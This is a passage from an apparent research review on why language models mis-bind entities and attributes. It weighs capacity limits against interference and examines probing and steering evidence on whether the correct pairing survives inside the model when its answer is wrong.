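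A decisive experiment would vary the popularity ratio and the similarity of the names separately, while keeping the number of tokens in each name the same. Kaplan and colleagues' random identifiers may not meet the last condition, because a string such as "Loc_fcfb42" probably takes more tokens than a realistic name, which would also lower the length ratio. The experiment would also need to sort wrong answers into facts about the similarly named person, other facts about the right person, and common guesses. Entanglement would be the better explanation if dissimilar names of equal length removed most of the "Leeds" answers, whereas overshadowing would be the better explanation if those answers persisted and rose only with the popularity ratio.

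## How mis-binding in text grows with load and interference

Models make more binding errors when a prompt contains more pairs, and researchers explain this in two ways. On the capacity account, a model can hold only so many pairings and loses the rest. On the interference account, it may keep every pairing, but the others disrupt retrieval of the relevant one. Errors should depend on the number of pairs under either account, but only under the interference account should they also depend on how similar the pairs are.

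### Counting the pairs a model can recall

Ravulapalli and Chadha gave models a list of K entities, each paired with a one-word task, and asked for the task of one randomly chosen entity. An answer counted as correct if the right task scored higher than every other task in the pool, so random guessing would succeed 4% of the time.

Some models struggle to recall even one pair, so the researchers compared each model with its own best performance:

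retained performance = (recall with K pairs − chance) / (recall with one pair − chance)

They call the load at which this falls to one half K₅₀. For a model that recalls a single pair 96% of the time, K₅₀ is the number of pairs at which recall drops to 50%. Across 11 models with up to 3 billion parameters, K₅₀ grew with the number of parameters, N:

K₅₀ = c · N^0.82

Doubling a model's size therefore raises K₅₀ by a factor of about 1.8. The formula explains 73% of the variation between models, but the 11 models come from only four families, and the confidence interval for the exponent runs from 0.67 to 1.25.

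The researchers also used a cruder measure for 30 models with up to 12 billion parameters, the length of the shortest tested list on which recall fell below the halfway point. One model could not recall even a single pair. For the others, this length ranged from 3 to 24, the longest the test allowed.

| Models | Threshold, in pairs |
|---|---|
| Pythia, 410 million to 12 billion parameters (five sizes) | 3, 4, 6, 4, 4 |
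| Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 7 billion parameters (four sizes) | 3, 10, 24, 16 |
| Median, training recipes from before 2023 | 3 |
| Median, newer recipes | 16 |

The largest Pythia model in the table has 29 times as many parameters as the smallest. If the formula held over that range, K₅₀ would rise about sixteenfold, but the threshold only rose from 3 to 4. Something other than size must matter, but the comparison cannot show what, because newer models differ from older ones in data, architecture and many other ways. The older and newer groups also overlap, since the older OPT-6.7B reached the limit of 24 while the newer OLMoE had a threshold of 6.

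The two measures do not always agree. OPT-1.3B has a K₅₀ of 38 but a threshold of 10. The GPT-2 models had thresholds of 3 in the broad test, but recalled single pairs so poorly in the newer test that the researchers excluded them. Among the 11 models with a measured K₅₀, the researchers detected no effect of training recipe after accounting for size, but only three of those models were newer.

A model could also reach a threshold of about 3 without remembering any pairings. If it remembered only the tasks on the list and guessed among them, it would be right half the time with two pairs and a third of the time with three. The weaker models do retain some pairings, however. With eight pairs, models with thresholds below 8 were right 27% to 38% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

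### Why a recall curve is not a measure of storage

Ravulapalli and Chadha point out that a limit on recall need not be a limit on storage. Suppose a model retains a pairing with probability s, can retrieve a retained pairing with probability a, and otherwise guesses with a chance b of being right. Then:

recall = b + (1 − b) · s · a

A model that loses half its pairings and one that keeps them all but can retrieve only half would have the same recall.

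The researchers' experiments with filler suggest that retrieval matters. Adding 256 tokens of unrelated text between the list and the question cut K₅₀ by roughly half, measured against recall without filler. But the filler also lowered recall of single pairs, by 2 percentage points in Qwen2.5-1.5B and by 54 in Pythia-410M. Measured against each model's lower single-pair recall with filler, the median K₅₀ was 96% of its value without filler. In most of these models, filler seems to make every pair harder to retrieve but has little further effect on how recall declines as the list grows.

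Training can also overcome some of the limits. A transformer with only 5 million parameters, trained directly on the task, learned to handle 3.7 pairs, while the formula predicts 0.14. This comparison is loose because it extends the formula far below the model sizes it was fitted to and uses a different measure of success. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*. They trained a two-layer transformer to solve working memory tasks perfectly, while much larger pretrained models still made errors. The transformer architecture therefore does not impose the limits that ordinary models show on such tasks.

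These results don't show that pairings interfere with each other. Ravulapalli and Chadha tested one version of that idea, that a model confuses entities whose activations overlap. An entity's position in the list helped predict errors, but adding the overlap hardly improved the predictions. When a model was wrong, it answered with the task of the entity that overlapped most in 12% to 19% of cases, compared with 20% expected by chance.

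The models also did not favour the tasks of neighbouring entities, although both the tag view and the competing-signals view predict that they would. These trials included the long filler, which may have changed the pattern of errors. The researchers also measured overlap at the entity's name, before the model had read that entity's task, so they may have missed interference between the pairings.

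### Repeated updates to the same items

Psychologists use the term *proactive interference* for the way earlier material makes later material harder to recall. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested language models for it. (They are Chupei Wang and Jiaqiu Vince Sun, not the Wang and Sun who studied the reversal curse.)

Their prompts repeatedly changed the values of up to 46 categories, and the model had to give the latest value of each. For example, a prompt might assign "Braque" to the category "visual art", then replace it with "Pollock", then "Basquiat", and finally "seascape", which is the correct answer. Updates to other categories, such as tools and landforms, came between these changes.

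Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of updates, U:

accuracy ≈ a − b log U

Going from 10 to 20 updates therefore reduced accuracy about as much as going from 100 to 200. The pattern held in models with 0.6 billion to more than 600 billion parameters, although accuracy declined more slowly in the largest ones.

The shape of the accuracy curve is a poor guide to the cause of the decline. A fixed capacity should produce good performance up to a limit and then a sudden fall. Wang and Sun found a gradual decline when they mixed the updates randomly, but when they presented them in a strict sequence, accuracy stayed near perfect up to a certain number of updates and then dropped almost to zero.

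In another test, Wang and Sun kept the updates the same and changed only how many categories the model had to report. Llama-4-Maverick was right almost every time when reporting two categories, but less than 5% of the time when reporting 46. They attribute the drop to interference, since the length of the input hardly changed. But the number of old values competing with each answer did not change either. The model had more items to track and a longer answer to write, so a capacity limit would explain the drop at least as well.

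Attempts to reduce the errors give better evidence of interference. Telling a model to forget earlier values did little, and often led it to answer with values from just before the instruction. Adding a fake exchange, in which the model seemed to have already answered a question about the earlier updates, worked much better. With this exchange, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well after 150 updates as it normally did after 30 to 45. The prompt still contained all the old values, so the improvement probably came from how the model treated them.

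These experiments provide less clear evidence about binding. Most errors were older values of the right category, not swaps between categories. In a larger study with the same design, *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, values from other categories made up only 0.7% of errors when models had to give the latest value. This low rate doesn't show that the models kept thousands of pairings apart, because each value's category was clear from the value itself. For example, a model can tell that "Braque" is not a tool without remembering anything from the prompt. The task therefore mainly tests whether a model can tie a value to its place in time.

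The larger study also examined whether one shared capacity limits recall. It tested 39 models on the first value of each category as well as the latest. If both kinds of recall depended on the same capacity, models that did well on one should have done well on the other, but the correlation was only 0.21. Model size explained 49% of the variation in recall of first values and 6% for latest values. Wang and Sun had found that larger models were better at recalling the latest value. This study included more models that use only some of their parameters at a time, which may have weakened the link between size and recall.

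On average, accuracy for the latest value fell from 94% with three values per category to 3% with 300. Claude Opus 4.5 was much more resistant, scoring 170 out of 188 on a summary of accuracy across all list lengths. The reasoning model o1 scored 22, about what it would get if it answered every question correctly with three values per category and none correctly with ten or more. Such an abrupt failure may be due more to the format or length of its answers than to interference.

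### Removing the competing items

Gong (2026) tested interference more directly in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* by weakening the competing items inside the model. The study used the N-back task, in which a model reads a series of letters and labels each one as matching or not matching the letter N places earlier. The model must link each letter to its position, much as other tasks require it to link a country to a person.

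Gong tested 15 models with up to 14 billion parameters on the N-back task, in which a model reports whether each letter matches the one N places earlier. Median d′, which is zero when a model cannot tell matches from non-matches and rises as it separates them better, fell from 2.57 at N = 1 to 0.91 at N = 4. In the two-back task, models wrongly reported a match for 79% of letters that matched the letter one or three places back, but only 4% of other non-matches.

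These errors could arise because attention is too imprecise to pick out the right position. They could also arise because information about other letters affects the decision even when attention is on the right one. Gong compared the two explanations by intervening on the models while N was 2, 3 or 4:

| Intervention | Median change in d′ |
|---|---|
| Sharpen the attention of the three most important heads | +0.05 |
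| Remove half the information about which letter each competing item is | +0.60 |
| Remove a random part of the activations of the same size | −0.03 |

Weakening the competitors helped in 42 of 43 combinations of model and N. With weakened competitors, Qwen2.5-14B did better on the three-back task than it normally did on the two-back task. The list was equally long in every condition, so a limit on the number of items does not easily explain the improvement.

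False matches fell from 20–30% of non-matches to about 10%, while models recognised about as many true matches as before. Gong left the target letter intact, which may have made it stand out, but if that explained the drop, models should also have recognised more true matches. The capacity account could still explain it if blurred letters take up less room.

Xiong and colleagues also found that pretrained models store several items in entangled representations, and that suppressing information about the items improves performance. Gong repeated a version of their method that removes a single direction from the activations, and the median gain was only 0.11. The benefit therefore depends heavily on how much of the competing information the method removes.

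*Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* gives simpler evidence that models can hold more items than they can use. Fifteen leading models could repeat a list of digits almost perfectly but did very badly at reversing it. Both tasks used the same number of digits, so the difficulty lay in manipulating them. But reversing a list is harder in several ways, so interference is only one possible reason for the errors.

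### Newer models and more natural text

Most of this evidence comes from artificial lists, and many of the models are small or old. Models looked especially weak in early studies of entity tracking, where they had to follow objects as they moved. In 2023, Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster found that models of up to 175 billion parameters, trained only on ordinary text, failed a task about objects in numbered boxes.

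*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) used short stories instead. A character might pick up an object, carry it to another room and put it down, and the question was where it ended up. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B were almost always right, even with four objects and four locations. People's accuracy on open questions fell from 87% in the simplest stories to 65% with three objects. However, people had 40 seconds to read each story, while a model can attend to the whole text as it answers.

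Smaller models also did better than the earlier studies suggested. Pythia models reached human-level accuracy at 410 million parameters when the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to right and wrong locations. Their accuracy rose from 54% at 70 million parameters to 90% at 12 billion, although their threshold for lists of pairs hardly changed with size. The two tasks differ, since the stories never had more than four objects and preferring the right location to a wrong one is easier than picking the right answer from 25.

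Such models can perform well on stories and still make binding errors. Tang and colleagues found a tag that suppresses a removed object everywhere, not just in one box, which causes errors that limited capacity would not explain.

The strongest current models also cope well with very similar items in long texts. In one test, a long conversation contains several identical requests, such as for a poem about tapirs, and the model has to return the reply to a particular one. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Long Context* (2025) describes this as harder than ordinary tests of finding one item, because the model has to retrieve information from several places.

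OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives results for conversations with eight identical requests:

| Length of conversation | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 256,000 to 512,000 tokens | 91.5% | 100.0% |
| 512,000 to 1 million tokens | 73.8% | 96.3% |

The requests differ only in their order, so the results show that GPT-6 Astra can keep at least eight very similar items apart over long distances. OpenAI used the model's best score across all levels of reasoning effort, so the model may have worked out the order step by step. The results do not show how well it would do with hundreds of similar items.

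### Keeping the number of pairs fixed

Interference seems to be at least part of the explanation for mis-binding, because models improve when researchers weaken competing items or add a fake exchange that makes old values seem to belong to a finished task. But most experiments that add pairs also add competitors, so they cannot separate the effect of interference from that of load.

A simplified version of Gong's model of the decision shows why. Suppose that the right item contributes a signal S, each of the other K − 1 items adds noise with variance v, and noise from other sources has variance σ². Then:

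d′ = S / √((K − 1)v + σ²)

This model has unlimited storage, but performance still falls as K rises. With invented values of 3 for S and 1 for σ², d′ is:

| Number of pairs | Dissimilar pairs (v = 0.05) | Similar pairs (v = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 5 | 2.74 | 2.12 |
| 17 | 2.24 | 1.34 |

Interference shows up only in the difference between the columns, because the decline down either column alone looks like a capacity limit. To detect interference, researchers need to vary similarity while keeping the number of pairs fixed.

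Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*. They gave five models with 4 to 14 billion parameters one problem to solve among a fixed number of irrelevant ones, and varied how closely the irrelevant ones resembled it. Similar distractors, which suggested a different operation or rule, lowered accuracy on maths problems and especially on analogies.

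Similarity had no such effect on questions about chains of connected entities, the question type closest to binding. The distractors in these questions used similar types of entity, but the names in the question still identified the right chain. This agrees with the finding from research on human working memory that swaps depend on how easily people confuse the cues. The result does not show what would happen if the names themselves were hard to tell apart.

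Enouen and Galhotra's comparison of positional encodings varied how similar the cues were. All three of their small models were worse at finding one key among four when the keys shared half their words. This is good evidence that similar cues cause errors at a fixed load, though only for small models and short lists.

Sentence order also affects accuracy. Accuracy fell from 98% to 95% when Gupta and colleagues shuffled the sentences within each chain, and to 84% when they mixed sentences from different chains, although the prompt contained the same information. A limit on the number of pairs cannot by itself explain this difference, which may reflect the difficulty of following a scattered argument as well as confusion between chains.

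A fuller experiment would use lists of, say, 4, 16 and 64 people and their countries, and test both similar and dissimilar names at each length. All the names should have the same number of tokens, and the person in the question should appear equally often at each position in the list. The experimenters would also have to check that the model could tell the similar names apart when the list was short, and count swaps separately from other errors.

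If errors come only from limited capacity, similar and dissimilar names should produce the same number of errors, and swaps should involve similar names no more often than others. If pairings interfere through their cues, similar names should produce more swaps, mostly between the people whose names are alike, and this difference should grow as the list gets longer. A drop in accuracy on longer lists of dissimilar names would be harder to interpret, since either limited capacity or the weaker interference that remains between any two names could cause it.

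## Whether the right pairing is still in the model when the answer is wrong

To answer a question about a list of pairs, a model has to form the right pairing as it reads the list, bring the right attribute to the last position when it reads the question, and score that attribute above the others. A fault at any of these steps can produce the same wrong answer. If the model never formed the pairing, the pairing is missing from the model. If the right attribute reached the last position but another one outscored it, the model had the right attribute and failed to use it. If the model formed the pairing but didn't bring the attribute to the last position, the pairing is easy to mistake for a missing one, because most researchers look only at that position.

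### Missing answers and wrong answers

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* first separates errors in which the model gives no answer from errors in which it gives the wrong one. In its main task, the prompt sets KEY1 to a word such as "apple" and KEY2 to another such as "banana", with filler after each, and then asks for KEY1. The model has failed to answer if its top-scoring token is not one of about 50 candidate words, and has answered wrongly if that token is a candidate other than "apple".

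In the main tests, the filler repeated the competing word "banana" 12 times. With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B was right 11% of the time, and in 65% of its errors it gave a wrong candidate. The paper reports that this share ranges from 65% to 100% on this task, but its results include 60% for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B. The 100% is for Gemma-2-2B, which made about four errors in 800 trials.

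The split between wrong candidates and missing answers also depends heavily on the filler. When the filler repeated a single token instead, only 21% of Qwen2.5-3B's errors at 256 tokens were wrong candidates, and at 1,024 tokens none were. Most errors were also missing answers when the filler repeated a competing word that the prompt had never assigned to a key. In the main task, Qwen2.5-3B's wrong candidates outnumbered its missing answers only when the filler repeated the value of KEY2.

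The researchers then trained a linear probe on the final layer to predict the right word. At 256 tokens, it was correct on 74% of the trials where Qwen2.5-3B had chosen a wrong candidate, compared with 2% for guessing. At 512 tokens it was correct on 39%. In a second task, which gave one key three values in turn and asked for the first, the figures were 35% and 12%. A probe halfway through the model did little better than guessing, so the right word became readable only in later layers.

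To describe such failures, the paper defines a *routing efficiency*:

efficiency = I(V; Y) / I(V; H)

Here I(V; Y) is the information that the model's answer Y gives about the right value V, and I(V; H) is the information about V in the model's final state H. A low efficiency means that the model has information it does not use. But the experiments give only rough lower bounds on both quantities, so they do not determine the ratio.

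The probe could also have succeeded without any information about which word belonged to which key. The question in the main task always asks for KEY1, so the probe could pick the assigned word that the filler does not repeat.

### Changing only the question

Ravulapalli and colleagues ruled out this kind of shortcut. They gave 16 models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters a list of eight pairs, then 64 random tokens, then a question about one of the pairs. Two models made too few errors to analyse. For the other 14, the probe identified the right word for an average of 32% of each model's wrong answers, 19.6 percentage points above the 12.5% expected from guessing among the eight words in the list.

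The median was 29%, so in a typical model the probe failed on most errors. Some of its successes were also probably luck. Suppose that it could read the pairing in a share r of the errors and guessed among the eight words in the rest:

0.29 = r + (1 − r) / 8

This gives an r of about 0.19, or roughly one error in five. The true share could be higher, because a linear probe can miss information that is encoded nonlinearly.

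| Model | Model's accuracy | Probe accuracy on the model's errors | Probe accuracy as the question changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 54% | 65% | 75% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 26% | 64% | 71% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 69% | 52% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57% | 28% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 27% | 14% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 17% | 9% | 16% |
| Pythia-410M | 11% | 8% | 11% |

The last column gives the results of the control, which keeps the list fixed and changes only the noun in the question. A probe that did not use the question would be right one time in eight. The probes were 37 percentage points more accurate than this on average, and they beat it in 15 of the 16 models.

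This control includes trials that the model answered correctly, so a high score alone is not evidence about errors. But in Pythia-1.4B, the probe followed the question 71% of the time, while the model was right only 26% of the time. The probe must therefore have read the correct pairing on many trials that the model got wrong.

In a repeat of the experiment with four pairs and no filler, the right pairing was readable in more of the errors. Across eight models, the probe was right on 47% to 80% of errors, compared with 25% for guessing. After the same correction for guessing as before, the pairing was readable in about 30% to 73% of errors. The two experiments used different sets of models, so the shorter list may not fully explain the difference.

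Results were much worse when a later instruction replaced a pairing, or when a pairing applied only within a stated part of the text. In these cases, probe accuracy on the model's wrong answers stayed close to chance, even for Pythia-1.4B. Telling the model that later instructions replace earlier ones did not improve its answers.

### Why a readable signal may go unused

A probe can show that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. Sometimes it doesn't even establish that the information is present. Barez and colleagues note that a probe may detect something that only correlates with the property of interest, and that a powerful enough probe can exploit noise.

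Ootani (2026), in *Input Pathways Shape Few-Shot, Not Zero-Shot, Binding in Tiny Transformers*, produced cases of both missing and unused information. The networks had about 6,000 to 10,000 parameters, so Ootani could test them on every possible input. Each scene had a left and a right object, each with a colour and a shape. Training covered every type of question except questions about the shape of the right object.

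When a network read the scene as text, a probe at the last position recovered the right object's shape 28% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing. When the network received a simple numerical code for the scene instead, the probe was correct 95% of the time. But the network then answered with the left object's shape in 71% or 87% of the scenes where the shapes differed, depending on the code. Changing the left object's shape usually changed the answer to match, while changing the right object's shape had almost no effect.

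These networks added the scene code to the vector at every position. The shape was readable at the end because Ootani's design put it there, not because the network retrieved it. The example shows that information can be present where the answer forms without influencing it, but it is a poor model of how a language model loses a pair.

Larger networks show the same mismatch. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer trained to count objects. In its final layers, probes could read the count from the patches containing objects with over 90% accuracy, but replacing the activations there did not change the answer. Replacing activations in the middle layers did change the answer, although probes read the count poorly there. A weak probe result therefore doesn't prove that a model isn't using the information.

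Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a probe for whether Gemma-2-9B would call a statement true or false. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. Of the 100 features most aligned with the probe, only 12 were among the 100 that most affected the model's answer. Removing features that appeared in both rankings flipped 13% to 27% of answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%.

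### Re-reading a pairing from its source

A model may also not need to keep a pairing at later positions. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, each of two objects had one colour in reality and another in a painting. For example, a cup might be blue in reality and green in the painting, while a bowl was red in reality and brown in the painting. When a later sentence mentioned the cup, probes could read the cup's colours there only 7 percentage points better than the bowl's in Qwen2.5-3B, and 9 points better in Pythia-2.8B. After about 16 sentences of filler, this advantage was gone.

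The researchers conclude that the model re-reads a pairing from its source when a question requires it. This fits the lookbacks Prakash and colleagues found, in which attention fetches stored information through a matching address. The leakage between the cup and the bowl may be smaller when the model faces a question, since the later sentence said only "Consider the cup" and did not require the model to separate the colours.

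If models re-read pairings in this way, a probe at the last position can miss a pairing that is intact at its source. A probe at the entity's name can also miss it. Ravulapalli and Chadha point out that activations at a name cannot contain an attribute that comes later in the text, but they can hold an address that helps the model find it.

Varying the filler after a list is another way to check whether the list's activations are at fault. Attention does not reach later text, so the filler cannot alter those activations. If a model answers correctly with harmless filler and wrongly with distracting filler, the list's activations were the same both times, and the fault must lie in fetching the attribute or using it. The same reasoning applies to Ravulapalli and Chadha's finding that filler made models worse at recalling even a single pair. It does not apply to errors that appear as a list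 grows, because earlier pairs can affect the activations of later ones.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* makes such a comparison using pairs of prompts that differed only in their filler. The model answered one prompt in each pair correctly and the other incorrectly. KEY1 and its value came before any filler, so their activations were identical in both. The researchers copied the output of one component at a time from the successful run into the failing run and measured how much of the right word's lost lead over its competitor each copy restored.

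Copying the output of a single late attention layer restored up to 18% of the lead in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, 23% in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 36% in Gemma-2-2B-it. This is good evidence that fetching had gone partly wrong. Copying the output of some late MLP layers from the successful run made the lead worse, by 20% for Qwen's last layer. The paper concludes that these layers corrupt the answer, but this is doubtful, because if the failing run's MLP outputs had been doing the damage, replacing them should have helped.

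### Steering towards the probe's answer

Ravulapalli and colleagues tested whether the information that their probe read could correct the model's output. For each possible answer, they averaged the activations from training trials where that answer was right. When the probe and the model disagreed on a new trial, they pushed the residual stream at the last position from the model's answer towards the probe's:

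h′ = h + α‖h‖ · (μ_probe − μ_model) / ‖μ_probe − μ_model‖

Here h is the residual stream at a chosen layer, μ_probe and μ_model are the averages for the two answers, and α sets the strength of the push. The method does not use the right answer, and it does nothing when the probe and the model agree.

With six pairs and 256 tokens of filler, steering raised accuracy in all eight models tested, by 16.8 percentage points on average. Random pushes of the same size repaired only 2% to 18% of errors. For comparison, the researchers also steered towards the right answer.

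| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Errors repaired, towards probe's answer | Errors repaired, towards right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32% | 75% | 67% | 94% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32% | 69% | 65% | 88% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 49% | 76% | 63% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36% | 47% | 29% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32% | 42% | 31% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 25% | 29% | 10% | 18% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 89% | 91% | 38% | 100% |
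| Qwen2.5-14B | 89% | 90% | 52% | 100% |

The last two columns show why steering fails. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, steering towards the right answer repaired nearly every error, so the main cause of failure was that the probe often predicted the wrong word. In DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, steering towards the right answer repaired only 18% of errors, so the activations at that layer and position had little effect on the output. The same problem appeared in four small models from outside the Pythia family, in a separate test that did not tune the layer and strength for each model. Steering also spoiled between 3% and 36% of answers that had been correct.

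The experiment shows that the decoded pairing can change the output in the right direction, which a probe alone cannot show. It does not show why the model failed to use the pairing unaided. The intervention itself carries the word from the probe to the output, and steering towards the right answer could work even in a model that had lost the pairing. The researchers also found that the output was no less sensitive to the relevant direction on wrong answers than on right ones. The errors therefore did not occur simply because the later layers were insensitive to the pairing, but their cause is still unknown.

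Steering can also fail because the experimenter chose the wrong direction, even when the model has a usable signal. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, replacing activations along a direction built from simple averages changed the colour Qwen2.5-3B reported 58% of the time, the same rate as for a random direction. Replacing them in a four-dimensional subspace that the researchers found by training changed the colour every time.

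The same study suggests that a model can use a pairing for one purpose and not another. In a task where an object's colour determined who received it, one subspace controlled the colour Qwen2.5-3B reported but had no effect on the recipient it named. A different subspace fully controlled the recipient but changed the reported colour only 32% of the time. The separation was less clean in Falcon3-3B.

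### Where steering did not work

Two studies that Ravulapalli and colleagues cite found that errors detectable inside a model were hard to correct. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with up to 7 billion parameters on trivia questions. They added a single direction that separated right answers from wrong ones, trying six strengths, and corrected none of the models' errors. They suggest that the direction may only correlate with errors, or that they may have applied it incorrectly.

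The method gave the model a single direction for "correct", which cannot indicate which answer is correct. Ravulapalli and colleagues instead chose a specific word for each trial. Trivia questions also depend on stored facts, which a model may lack. The probes were not very accurate either, and would rank a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one only 58% to 73% of the time.

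*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 400 medical cases, 144 of which needed urgent attention. Qwen2.5-7B flagged 45% of the urgent cases, while a probe on its activations ranked an urgent case above a harmless one 98% of the time. The best of four correction methods fixed 24% of the missed cases and turned 6% of the correct ones wrong. Another fixed 20% but turned 53% wrong, and did no better than changing concepts at random.

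The gap between the probe and the model is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Doctors wrote 132 of the 144 urgent cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that detected only the source of the text would score about 83% on the same measure. The task also involves judging a whole case rather than identifying one of several attributes in a list, so the study is weak evidence about binding errors in either direction.

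### Restating the pair

Restating the right pair can also repair errors, without editing the activations directly. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* restated it every 128 tokens, and Qwen2.5-3B went from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400 with 1,024 tokens of filler. Restating did almost nothing for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in the three-value task with 2,048 tokens, where the model had stopped naming candidate words. In a more natural task based on notes, also with 2,048 tokens, it raised accuracy from 43% to 60% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 82% to 100% for Gemma-2-9B-it.

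These gains do not show whether the model had lost the original pairing or had failed to retrieve it, because a fresh copy near the question would help in either case. The researchers also designed controls that restated something irrelevant or the wrong value, but did not report results for them.

Ravulapalli and colleagues restated only the pair that their probe had decoded, so any gain had to come from information already in the model. Accuracy rose by an average of 20.5 percentage points across six models, while restating a wrong pair in the same format lowered it by 9.6 points. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B's gain of 41 points is puzzling because the probe in the main experiment had decoded the right word on only 14% of that model's errors. A probe that weak could not produce such a large gain, so the two experiments must have differed in some important way. The researchers did not keep the individual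 trials that might explain it.

### Telling lost pairings from failed use

The pairing is most clearly intact when the error is caused by distracting text after a list. Later text cannot change the model's representation of the list, so the model must have failed to fetch the attribute or to use it. With 256 tokens of filler, the right word often seems to have reached the end of Qwen2.5-3B, but the model ranked another word higher. At longer distances the probe found the right word less often, which suggests that the model was failing to fetch it. Many errors in OPT-1.3B, Pythia-1.4B and OLMo-2-7B also seem to be failures to use the attribute, because probes could read the right pairing in roughly 45% to 60% of them, after allowing for lucky guesses.

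Errors in the weakest models, and errors about pairings that a later instruction has replaced, look more like lost pairings. However, the evidence for loss is mostly the lack of a signal at the last position, and some of these models may have kept the pairing at its source. The strongest models make few errors to classify. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* found no swaps in leading models with up to eight objects, and the researchers ran those models through interfaces that do not expose activations.

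To help separate the cases, an experimenter could follow each error by asking the same question about the same list with the filler removed. A correct answer would usually mean that the pairing had been intact at its source, though some correct answers would be lucky guesses. If the model repeated the error, the pairing may have been lost, and the experimenter could then probe or replace the activations at the list itself.

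## Whether binding failures form a distinct class of false outputs

A separate label for binding errors is useful only if it adds information that "wrong answer" lacks, such as where the fault lies or how to correct it. The answer alone provides little of this information, because a model can wrongly place Alice in Thailand when it loses the pairing between Alice and her country, fails to retrieve that pairing, or scores Thailand above the correct country.

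Binding errors would have a good claim to be a distinct class if they passed four tests:

1. *More swaps than guessing predicts.* When the model is wrong, it gives another entity's attribute more often than it would by guessing.
2. *Separation from other errors.* Binding errors become more or less common without other errors doing the same.
3. *An internal mark.* Something in the model's activations distinguishes binding errors from other errors.
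4. *A specific repair.* Some change to the model or the prompt corrects binding errors but does little for other errors.

### What guessing alone would produce

In Ravulapalli and colleagues' main task, the prompt pairs eight nouns with eight action words from a pool of 25. Seven of the 24 possible wrong answers are in the prompt, and giving one of them is a swap. If a model guessed evenly from the whole pool, 7/24, or 29%, of its errors would be swaps. If it guessed only among the eight words in the prompt, all of its errors would be swaps. If it guessed each way half the time, swaps would make up 63% of its errors.

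Any swap rate from 29% to 100% is therefore compatible with guessing. A rate near 100% is realistic, since models asked to recall from a list seldom answer with a value that was not in the prompt. A guess from the list is still a binding error if the model registered all the words but lost track of which noun each belonged to. But if the model ignored the question and repeated any word from the list, its error gives no information about pairings. Ravulapalli and colleagues do not report how many wrong answers were swaps, and in their steering experiment they scored only the six words in the prompt, so every error had to be a swap.

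Researchers can measure how a model guesses by removing the right answer from the prompt. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* replaces the right value with the word "REDACTED", leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged and records how often the model still gives that value. If the model gave the same competing word with or without the right value in the prompt, its swaps would reflect how it guesses rather than which pairings it confuses.

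The pattern of swaps is better evidence than their number. If a model guesses evenly among the wrong items in a list of n, it will name a direct neighbour of the right item 2/n of the time on average, or 25% for eight items. About 50 of 200 swaps would then involve neighbours, so 80 would be strong evidence against even guessing. If the model is confusing neighbouring pairs, its wrong answers should also change with the noun in the question, whereas a model biased towards the last item will keep naming that item.

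By this standard, the evidence from prompts is mixed. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that answers clustered around the indicated position, but in runs they had edited. Ravulapalli and Chadha found no preference for neighbours in the ordinary errors of small models. Similarity gives clearer support, because Enouen and Galhotra's models made more errors when the keys resembled each other, even with the same number of keys.

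If there are ten possible colours and a picture contains three objects of different colours, random guessing about one object would make 22% of wrong answers swaps, because two of the nine wrong colours belong to the other objects. On the *InstaBind-Lite* photographs, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave about four swaps for every answer that fit no object in the group, while Gemini-3.5-Flash gave about six swaps for every ten such answers. Swaps made up more than 22% of both models' errors, but real colours are not evenly distributed. Many cars are white, black or grey, so a guess will often match another car in the picture.

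Counting the wrong answers that recombine true facts is almost useless for stored facts, because nearly every real city is somebody's birthplace, so nearly any wrong city for Marie Curie's birth joins parts of two true facts. Researchers can test for recombination only if they name the suspected source in advance. For example, they could predict that a model will give Pierre Curie's birthplace more often for Marie Curie than for other scientists born in Warsaw. Zhang and colleagues name the expected wrong answer in their tests of knowledge overshadowing, but it is also the most common answer in the training data, so a model that was guessing would also tend to give it.

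### Whether the errors vary independently

If a model does well on one kind of question and badly on another, the second kind may be harder. For example, *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* reports that LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 0.82 to 0.87 on whether an object was present but did little better than chance on spatial relations. The paper treats spatial errors as one of several binding failures, but the model's strong bias towards answering "true" could also explain the near-chance scores.

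Better evidence comes from cases where one model does better on the first task and another does better on the second, because a difference in difficulty cannot explain both. Enouen and Galhotra's small models show this pattern. Removing rotary encoding from the non-local layers made them worse at picking one key among similar ones but much better at returning several values for one key.

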